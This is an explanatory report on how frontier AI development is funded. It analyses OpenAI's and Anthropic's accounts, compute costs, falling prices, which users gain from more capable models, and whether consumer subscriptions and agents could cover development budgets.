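# Who Uses Highly Capable AI, and Whether Consumers Can Pay for Its Development

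## What frontier AI costs and where the money comes from

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). Building and running these models takes staff time and, above all, compute, the computing power that developers buy or rent as chips and data centers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. Google pays for Gemini within a much larger business, so the clearest information on the finances of frontier AI comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

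Part of that compute goes to frontier development, meaning the research, experiments and training that produce the next frontier model. A developer pays for this before the model brings in any revenue, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Most of the rest goes to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Inference costs grow with use, including use by people who pay nothing.

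Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for AI is mostly inference. If a customer pays $100 and the answers cost $60 to produce, the gross margin is 40%. The remaining $40 has to cover sales, advertising and administration as well as development, so a developer can earn a decent gross margin and still lose billions of dollars a year.

Fast-growing companies also like to quote run-rate revenue, which Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) defines as recent revenue extrapolated to an annual rate. Often that means one month's revenue times twelve. The result can differ a good deal from what a company has earned. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion a year at that pace. Yet it told investors that it had ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue, according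 to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Both figures can be right, since a run rate taken at the end of a growing quarter reflects its best weeks. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier, which is a reason to prefer revenue already booked wherever a company gives it.

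### The funding identity

One line of arithmetic connects these quantities:

*Development budget = revenue − cost of serving users − other operating costs + new capital*

New capital here means money raised from outside the business by selling shares or borrowing, including whatever is left over from earlier fundraising. The line is true by definition and can't be used by itself to predict anything. It is useful because anyone who thinks frontier development is affordable has to say which term will grow or which cost will shrink.

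OpenAI's 2025 accounts give values for almost every term in the identity. OpenAI did not publish the accounts, but in June 2026 *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the independent journalist Ed Zitron, reported figures from leaked audited documents, which the Financial Times verified independently. The table rearranges these figures to follow the identity. The "left for development" row is calculated by subtraction and does not appear in the accounts.

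| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Left for development | −0.97 | −1.73 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's gross margin rose from about 28% to about 43%, but customers' payments still covered only the cost of serving users and most of the company's other overheads. New capital had to cover the remaining $1.73 billion and all $19.18 billion of research and development. Much of the marketing was arguably a choice, made to win users faster. If OpenAI had spent nothing on sales and marketing and kept the same revenue, it would have had about $4 billion for research and development, roughly a fifth of what it spent.

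The loss more than doubled even though revenue grew 3.5-fold and research and development spending grew 2.5-fold. That spending started from a higher base than revenue, so it rose by $11.4 billion while revenue rose by $9.4 billion.

Half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft. Zitron puts the amount at $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion recorded as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Zitron plausibly infers that the research and development sum was mostly the cost of training models. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* draws attention to this double role, in which a developer's largest supplier is also one of its investors.

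### Why the net loss is so much larger

OpenAI's net loss for 2025, reported in June 2026 headlines as $38.5 billion, was almost twice its operating loss. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. A net loss also includes financing and changes in the value of financial claims on the company, which together made up almost half of OpenAI's net loss.

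The largest was a charge of $41.55 billion, which *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) connects with OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. It came from convertible interests and warrants, which are claims that their holders can turn into ownership. If an investor puts in $1 billion on such terms and the company's value then triples, the claim is worth about $3 billion. Until the claim becomes ordinary stock, accounting rules can treat it as something the company owes, so the company records the investor's $2 billion gain as a loss, even though it pays out no cash.

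After smaller items such as interest, OpenAI's net loss was $60.35 billion. The company assigned $21.82 billion of that to holders of noncontrolling interests (owners of stakes in parts of the group other than the parent company), leaving $38.53 billion. Zitron found the equivalent step in the 2024 accounts unclear and declined to guess at it. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the underlying loss at "closer to $8 billion" excluding the conversion charge. That figure is hard to reconcile with the operating loss of $20.92 billion, which already excludes the charge. The operating loss is the better guide to who pays for development.

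Anthropic's accounts have the same feature on a larger scale. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile that draws on the company's securities filing, reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of that loss, while the operating loss was $567 million.

### The third quarter of 2026

In its latest figures, given to investors on November 10, 2026, OpenAI reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina reports that documents seen by the Wall Street Journal show an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

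Anthropic's figures come from the filings for its stock market listing. The amended filing of November 2 reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. It also reports an operating loss of $567 million, following an operating profit of $974 million. The company, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

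The two losses are defined differently. OpenAI's adjusted figure excludes stock pay, which reached $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's report. Anthropic's $567 million loss includes stock pay. With stock pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which excludes stock pay and the donation charges, was 15%, a profit of about $2.5 billion. On either basis, the two companies' results differed by about $13 billion for the quarter.

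Stock pay belongs in the identity even though it uses no cash. Employees accept shares in place of wages they might have received, and the existing owners are left with a smaller part of the company. In effect, stock pay is another form of new capital.

So in this quarter, Anthropic's customers paid for nearly all of the company's costs, including development, while OpenAI's customers paid for less than half of theirs. By Sacra's reading of the filing, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing's October version, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

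Anthropic still sought more money. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62 billion before fees. Nearly breaking even in one quarter does not show how the company will pay for the next few years, especially since it has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases.

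### Counting sales through cloud partners

Anthropic's revenue lead of about $7 billion in the quarter is an imprecise measure of how much more its customers spend, because the two developers record sales made through cloud providers differently. Many businesses buy a model through a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which runs it in its own data centers and bills the customer, instead of buying directly from the developer.

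Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes both methods, which accountants call gross and net counting. Anthropic uses the gross method. It books everything the customer pays as revenue, then pays the cloud provider for the compute and gives it a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI used the net method, booking only 20% of what the customer paid and not paying for the compute. If a bank spent $100 on a model through its cloud provider, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and large costs, while OpenAI under its earlier arrangement would have recorded $20 and almost no costs. Dina reports that OpenAI still counts only its share of some partner sales.

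US accounting rules allow both methods, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out. The choice greatly changes revenue but barely affects operating profit, because gross counting adds the same amount to revenue and costs. The two companies' losses are therefore safer to compare than their sales. Gross margins are also hard to compare because, as Futurum Group notes, Anthropic records the partner's cut under sales and marketing, where it does not reduce gross margin.

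### How much goes to development, and how fast it grows

Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's 2025 costs, but that figure combines salaries with compute. Epoch AI has separated the two as far as it could for three other developers. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The Anthropic column is less reliable because it uses press reports from December 2025 of the company's own projections, though the $4.5 billion of revenue in those reports was close to the $4.59 billion Anthropic later disclosed.

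| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with all other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| *Revenue* | *$4.5 billion* | *$53 million* | *$27 million* |
| *Total spending* | *$9.7 billion* | *$314 million* | *$312 million* |

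All three spent more on compute for developing models than for running them for users. OpenAI likewise paid Microsoft about $1.75 for research and development for every dollar it paid for serving models. The split was more uneven at developers with less revenue, because a company with few customers pays little for inference but must still train a competitive model. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on development compute alone.

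No such split is available for Anthropic in late 2026. Its filing reports $9.86 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the third quarter, but Sacra warns that this total includes spending on things other than serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate gross margin.

Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated November 5). The amount of computation used to train frontier language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. The difference comes largely from better chips, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the successor to a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $12 billion in two years.

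Total compute spending, including inference, has grown at a similar pace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Revenue has to grow faster than these rates for customers to cover the costs. Anthropic's did, rising twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which brought the company close to break-even. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same year, about as fast as its compute spending, and it continued to lose money. Twelvefold growth cannot last long at this size, and Anthropic's has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

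### The possible payers

Individuals pay monthly subscriptions, though TechSpot counted only about 50 million subscribers among ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users in June 2026. Advertisers can pay to reach people who don't subscribe. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 and said in August that they were on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore. Companies pay for staff accounts and model usage. They now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue and most of Anthropic's, 79% of which comes from usage charges. Governments also buy AI services, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists sales to governments and enterprises among the revenue streams of China's leading developers. A developer can also use its own models, as Anthropic does when its chip designers use Claude for engineering, and gain cheaper or faster research in place of revenue. Investors cover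 the remaining costs in return for a claim on future profits.

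## Which users gain from more capable models

Someone can use AI every day and still have little reason to pay for the best version of it. What a developer can charge for a new frontier model depends on how much more it is worth to a user than the cheapest model that would also do the job. Economists call this difference the marginal value, and it puts a ceiling on the extra price:

*Most a user will pay extra for the better model = value of the better model's work − value of the cheaper model's work*

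Someone who asks for a recipe gains almost nothing from a more capable model. A less capable model also suggests a decent dinner, and the user probably couldn't tell which model wrote the recipe.

A programmer who hands a day's work to a model has more to gain, because the job has many steps that build on one another. Suppose there are 50 steps and one uncaught mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 61% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it 95% of the time. If the day's work is worth $800 and a failed attempt is worth nothing, the better model is worth about $280 more per job. The same improvement would spare the cook nine bad recipes in a thousand. Real coding tools catch some of their own mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but it still tends to widen as tasks get longer.

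A laboratory seeking a new drug has far more at stake in each answer. If a successful drug would be worth $1 billion, a model that raises the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $10 million. The laboratory gets that benefit only if the model helps with whatever is holding the project back. A team that already has more promising molecules than it can test gains little from a model that proposes more of them, but might gain a lot from one that is better at choosing which to test.

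### What people do with AI

The usual baseline is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues. OpenAI, whose economists wrote it with Deming, of Harvard, says the paper draws on 1.5 million consumer conversations. Software sorted the messages so that no person had to read them. Silicon Canals reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total over the sample period, roughly May 2024 to June 2025. Work messages also grew, but more slowly. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending some 18 billion messages a week. Because the study covers consumer use, it misses work done on accounts that employers pay for.

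Newer research gives a similar picture of private use. A paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use was the largest category in all four countries, and coursework was about as common as paid work. Users did not delegate more tasks over time, but conversations in which they mainly express themselves grew to about a fifth of the total. For work use, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites OpenAI Signals, the company's newer worldwide data, in which writing makes up about 40% of work-related conversations.

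Claude's users do more paid work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified about 35% of conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Those figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for handing over longer tasks. Newer users are also shifting the mix toward questions that a cheaper model can already answer. NeuronFeed, summarizing the March edition, reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, while questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance became more common.

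Demand for capability is easier to see in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Opus, the most capable model family in the June data, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Default settings and subscription limits may account for some of that gap, so it doesn't cleanly measure what users would choose. But people also delegate more of the work in Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Companies that connect their own software to Claude also delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of such business use followed automation patterns, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai.

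The June report also compares how much computing different kinds of work use, measured in tokens, the units of text (roughly a short word or part of one) by which developers measure and bill usage. Work conversations that matched the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those that matched the worst-paid third. Building an app took more than three times the median number of tokens, and a typical explanation took about a fifth of the median. There are large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but their tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. Token counts measure how much AI people use on valuable work, but they don't directly measure how much people would lose by switching to a cheaper model.

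Scientific research is a very small part of ChatGPT use. OpenAI (2026) counted 8.4 million weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics in January 2026, from about 1.3 million people. That is equivalent to about one in 2,000 of the 18 billion weekly messages sent in July 2025.

### When a cheaper model is good enough

Tasks such as writing a recipe don't get harder from year to year, but the models that can do them keep getting cheaper. Some people therefore argue that ordinary consumers will soon have a good enough model, if they don't already, and will have no reason to pay for the next one.

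*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's measurements of how quickly AI prices are falling. The measurements track the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. At the average rate of decline, AI work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and $0.60 in two.

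Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a developer has only a short time to earn back the cost of developing it.

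The 13-fold annual fall in price is an average over a few tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for another. Benchmarks also leave out the cost of checking and correcting a model's work, which matters more to a company than to someone planning dinner. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr also objected that prices may be falling partly because investors are subsidizing users. Subsidies could explain some of the drop, but a subsidy covering half the price halves it only once, so it can't produce a 13-fold fall every year.

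Open-weight models, free alternatives whose parameters anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Someone content with last year's frontier model can therefore run something similar at home for little more than the cost of the hardware and electricity.

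Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten frontier developers less than it seems, because those developers are also making any given level of performance cheaper. The GPQA example supports him, since OpenAI made both models. But a developer can keep its customers and still lose revenue. If the price of an answer falls 725-fold, as it did in that case, a customer will keep spending the same amount only by asking for 725 times as many answers, or for much harder ones.

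AI models still have plenty of room to improve at workplace tasks. In a November 2026 test included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the organization's work. The six included the two that led Epoch's own capability index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### New demand from agents and amateurs

The good-enough argument assumes that people's needs stay the same. Better models might lead people to try tasks they would never have given an older model. Personal agents that send email and make purchases could turn ordinary errands into long tasks, where reliability is worth paying for. So far, the evidence that people are delegating more to AI is stronger for work than for private life. An August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that one in five workers now gives AI tasks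 that they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

Amateur experts are another possible source of demand, and codebreaking provided an example in the autumn of 2026. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the cipher in six hours, and Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of a similar case, in which a user asked the model to try the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine. The model picked a message, guessed that a place name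 appeared in it twice, wrote its own codebreaking software and found the key.

These users could get a solution from a frontier model but not from a cheaper one. The historian Breen (2026) makes the same point about his field in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*. He expects groups of historians working with current frontier models to make many advances, and says this was not true even a year earlier.

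It's hard to know how much money there is in this. Church works with AI for a living and is not a typical subscriber. Such problems can also run out. Tomokiyo said in mid-October that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list in about a month. A few hard ones remain, with too little data for AI to work from. Breen expects the models to do best where experts have already identified the problem, the sources are digitized and someone can clearly confirm or refute the answer. Many hobbies and family archives may contain such problems. But if prices keep falling as they have, a much cheaper model will soon be able to solve them too, and the developer will need to find harder ones.

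### Research or ordinary work

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that scientific research is very unlikely to be the greatest source of AI's value. Some people expect that it will be, in which case the main users of frontier models would be scientists and the organizations that fund them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both emphasized research when describing what AI could do for the world.

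Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of labor grew by about 1.9% a year. The essay attributes about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development, half of it privately funded, so R&D explains only around a fifth of the growth. Investment in buildings and equipment explains about half, and much of the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. On this reasoning, AI that can do ordinary jobs has a much larger market than AI that can only do research.

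Companies also capture only part of the value of their discoveries, because competitors and the public benefit too. A laboratory will therefore pay less for a research model than its results are worth to society. Research jobs are also harder to automate than they look. Erdil and Barnett examine 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett conclude that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will already be doing much of the work in other jobs.

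The historical figures are the weakest part of this argument. They come from a period when skilled researchers were scarce, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if research labor suddenly became abundant. The essay accepts that fully automated R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Economic output also excludes much of the value people would place on a cure for a disease, although a developer can't charge for that part.

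Another reply is that if AI can improve AI, a developer might gain more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that developers will concentrate on skills useful for AI research, and that for a year or two public models will be much worse at unrelated work than they could be. Erdil and Barnett doubt that such a feedback loop would go far without more computing power for experiments. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, also for Epoch, adds that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

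Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions from August and September. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and hardly at all for the kinds of task that include most physical work. The study also modeled how much AI could increase output in statistics and computer science. Output would roughly double with current capabilities, and could rise 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. Both scenarios depend on the study's assumptions, but the gap between them suggests that better models could still be very valuable in some fields.

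Scientists still supervise the AI's work closely. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise.

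If Erdil and Barnett are right, the main users will be companies in almost every industry, which can pay for AI with money they now spend on wages. Developers would then do best to make agents that can reliably operate office software. The test on Epoch's own tasks suggests that these companies would still gain from better models. If research matters most, the main buyers will be drug companies, laboratories, governments and the AI developers themselves. There are far fewer of these buyers, so each would have to pay much more. Programmers are important customers in either case, because businesses and scientists both need software. Under both views, most private users would gain indirectly, through cheaper goods or new medicines, without buying the newest model.

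## What consumer subscriptions can bring in

Most private users gain little from the newest model, but tens of millions of them still pay a monthly fee for AI. Some want higher usage limits, and others want a better model for the occasional hard question. What their payments add up to depends on three numbers:

*Annual subscription revenue = users × conversion rate × average monthly price × 12*

The conversion rate is the share of a product's users who pay for it. If a service has 100 million users and 5% of them pay $20 a month, it takes in $1.2 billion a year. Doubling the number of users, the conversion rate or the price would double the revenue if the other two stayed the same, but in practice they affect each other. A price cut usually raises the conversion rate, and a service that already has most of the users in rich countries has to find new ones in countries where people can afford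 less.

### Users, payers and prices

OpenAI said at a press briefing on December 2, 2026, that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. About one user in twelve therefore pays, or 8.3% (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The usual figure around the start of the year was about 5%, but it covered only people who subscribed for themselves, while the new total also includes accounts that companies buy for their staff.

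OpenAI's figures from February, which DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* repeats, allow a fairer comparison. ChatGPT then had 900 million weekly users, over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. Individual subscribers made up about 5.6% of users, and adding business users brought the paying share to 6.6%. Counting both groups, that share rose to 8.3% in nine months.

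OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are individuals and how many are business users. If there are still 9 million business users, the other 91 million are individuals, and the individual conversion rate is 7.6%. If the number of business users has tripled, the rate is 6.1%. The rate would have stayed flat only if business users had nearly quadrupled, to about 33 million. So it has probably risen to between 6% and 7.5%, from about 4% in the spring of 2025, when some 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users paid.

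Anthropic's revenue gives a rough upper limit on what consumer subscriptions to Claude bring in. If usage charges were still 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, everything else came to about $3.6 billion, or $14 billion a year, and part of that was subscriptions bought by companies. Consumer revenue from Gemini is harder to estimate because Google sells it in plans that also include cloud storage, and some subscribers are paying mainly for the storage.

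ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States and about $5 in countries such as India. Plus costs $20, and Pro, which OpenAI launched at $200, is now available for $100. Other developers have similar price tiers. In early 2026, Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Pro and $100 or $200 for Claude Max, while Google's plans ranged from about $8 to $250.

Until 2026, nearly all ChatGPT subscribers paid $20 a month. The Information put ChatGPT's subscription revenue for 2025 at close to $10 billion, which is what 42 million people would pay at that price over a full year. That fits well with the 50 million individual subscribers reported in February, since the number of subscribers grew during 2025.

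### How many subscribers development would need

If subscriptions had a gross margin of 30%, each $20 monthly payment would leave $6 for research and development, or $72 a year per subscriber. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Covering all of that from subscriptions would take about 264 million subscribers, who would pay about $63 billion a year in total.

The table repeats the calculation for other prices, margins and budgets. The 43% margin is OpenAI's for 2025, and 70% is closer to what an ordinary software company earns. The $50 billion budget is roughly what OpenAI would spend on research and development if that spending grew 2.5-fold, as it did in 2025.

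| Development budget | Gross margin | Revenue needed | Subscribers at $20 | Subscribers at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19 billion | 30% | $63 billion | 264 million | 660 million |
| $19 billion | 43% | $44 billion | 184 million | 460 million |
| $19 billion | 70% | $27 billion | 113 million | 283 million |
| $50 billion | 30% | $167 billion | 694 million | 1.74 billion |
| $50 billion | 70% | $71 billion | 298 million | 744 million |

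ChatGPT's 100 million paying users are well short of most of these numbers. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year. At a 30% margin, that would leave $7.2 billion, less than 40% of the 2025 development cost. To reach 264 million paying users at the current conversion rate, ChatGPT would need about 3.2 billion weekly users.

The third row shows the most favorable case, in which ChatGPT has a software company's margins and OpenAI's budget stays at its 2025 level. ChatGPT would then need only 13 million more subscribers than it has, provided they all paid $20. But OpenAI's budget has grown, and a developer that froze its spending would soon be selling an old model. If subscriptions had to cover $50 billion at a 30% margin, the number of people paying $8 would have to exceed the number who now use ChatGPT, including those who use it for free.

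The $8 column is also too optimistic, because it is based on the same margin as the $20 plan. If a subscriber costs $14 a month to serve, the developer makes $6 a month at $20 but loses the same amount at $8. To earn 30% on the cheaper plan, the developer must cut the cost to $5.60 by limiting use or providing a smaller model.

Other costs would further raise the number of subscribers needed. OpenAI spent $7.3 billion on marketing and administration in 2025, and covering that as well would take 365 million people paying $20 a month instead of 264 million. If each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users cost 50 cents a month to serve, and the margin didn't already allow for them, they would add $6.6 billion a year. That would take another 92 million subscribers, unless advertising covered the cost.

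### Heavy users and usage caps

A flat fee suits products such as film streaming, where extra use costs the provider almost nothing. AI subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing for extra requests, but each request uses the developer's compute, so a few heavy users can cost the developer much of the profit it makes on everyone else.

Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine of them cost $8 each to serve, and the tenth, who runs an agent all day, costs $100. Together they pay $200 and cost $172, which leaves a margin of 14%. Without the tenth person, the margin would be 60%. The developer should expect customers like the tenth, because people who plan to use AI heavily have the most reason to subscribe.

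In the autumn of 2026, Elon Musk said that the costs of Grok Bot, an agent from his company SpaceX, were "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. He was replying to a user who had run out of allowance four days early and wanted a reset, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agent had reached 800,000 paid weekly users. The company cut how much subscribers could use it. ChatGPT users also complained about new limits, calling them the "end of an era", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high'*.

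With a cap, a flat fee buys a limited amount of work, and a subscriber who needs more has to wait or move to a more expensive plan. The $100 and $200 plans exist largely to separate heavy users from light ones without charging for each request. *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) links the changes OpenAI made to its plans in September to a shortage of compute. When compute is short, a heavy subscriber also uses capacity that the developer could have sold to someone else.

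Caps limit the losses on heavy users, but they don't help the developer collect more from the users who get the most value. Many of these users are prosumers, individuals who pay for an AI subscription to do professional work. The programmer in the earlier example gained about $280 per job from a better model. Over 20 jobs a month that is $5,600, and even the most expensive consumer plan collects only a small part of it. The developer could charge by the amount of work instead, but most private users would dislike thinking about the cost of every question.

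### The $8 plan and the forecast of 122 million

A cheaper plan brings in people who would never pay $20, but it also lets existing subscribers pay less, and OpenAI expected many of them to switch. Projections from the start of 2026, obtained by The Information, showed Go growing about 36-fold to 112 million subscribers during the year while Plus shrank by 80% to about 9 million. Pro subscribers would double in number but remain below 1% of ChatGPT's projected total of 122 million consumer subscribers.

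The growth rates show roughly where each plan started. The revenue row below is subscribers multiplied by list price, with a range for Go because some of its subscribers pay $8 and others about $5.

| | Start of 2026 (implied) | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Go subscribers | 3 million | 112 million |
| Plus subscribers | 45 million | 9 million |
| Annual revenue from both plans | about $11 billion | $9 billion to $13 billion |
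| Average monthly price | about $19 | $6 to $9 |

So OpenAI expected to have two and a half times as many subscribers paying about the same amount in total. The company hoped the extra revenue would come from ads shown to people on the cheaper plan. The strategy made little sense as a way to raise subscription revenue alone, because each person who moves from Plus to Go reduces OpenAI's revenue by $12 a month. Replacing that takes one and a half new Go subscribers at the American price, or more than two at the Indian price.

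The forecast also shows how much a relatively small number of expensive subscriptions can bring in. A million Pro subscribers paying $200 a month, the price when OpenAI made the forecast, would bring in $2.4 billion a year, more than the $2.2 billion from the nine million remaining Plus subscribers.

In early December, ChatGPT had just over 100 million paying users, including business users, who numbered more than 9 million in February. Unless the number of business users had fallen since then, at most a little over 90 million were consumer subscribers, around 30 million fewer than OpenAI had projected for the year. Growth from 50 million in February is still very fast for a paid product.

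It is less clear whether tens of millions of people left Plus, since OpenAI has not published numbers for each plan. Its revenue is consistent with either possibility. Businesses supply more than half of that revenue, so consumers contributed less than $5 billion in the third quarter. Plus subscribers would have paid $2.7 billion of that if all 45 million had stayed, or about $540 million if only 9 million were left. At the third-quarter pace, OpenAI's consumer revenue, including advertising, was less than $20 billion a year, compared with the $63 billion in the worked example.

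### Whether people will pay more for agents

Since conversion is rising slowly and the average price is probably falling, the best hope for subscriptions is a product that people value much more than a chatbot. Personal agents are the obvious candidate. OpenAI's version, Dots, works in the background with whatever accounts the user connects. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The agent detects the drop, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

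At a conference in December, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that Dots had found people refunds and caught a tax advisor's mistake, and that users were getting "thousands of dollars of value" from a $20 subscription (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Well, that’s true, but’*). Brockman was promoting the product, and a few good stories don't show what a typical subscriber saves. Ortiz (2026), a more independent source, is a reporter who had rarely found agents helpful. In *Dots opens up*, she describes being won over when Dots began sending useful alerts without being asked. But she is also only one user, and a technology reporter may not be a typical one.

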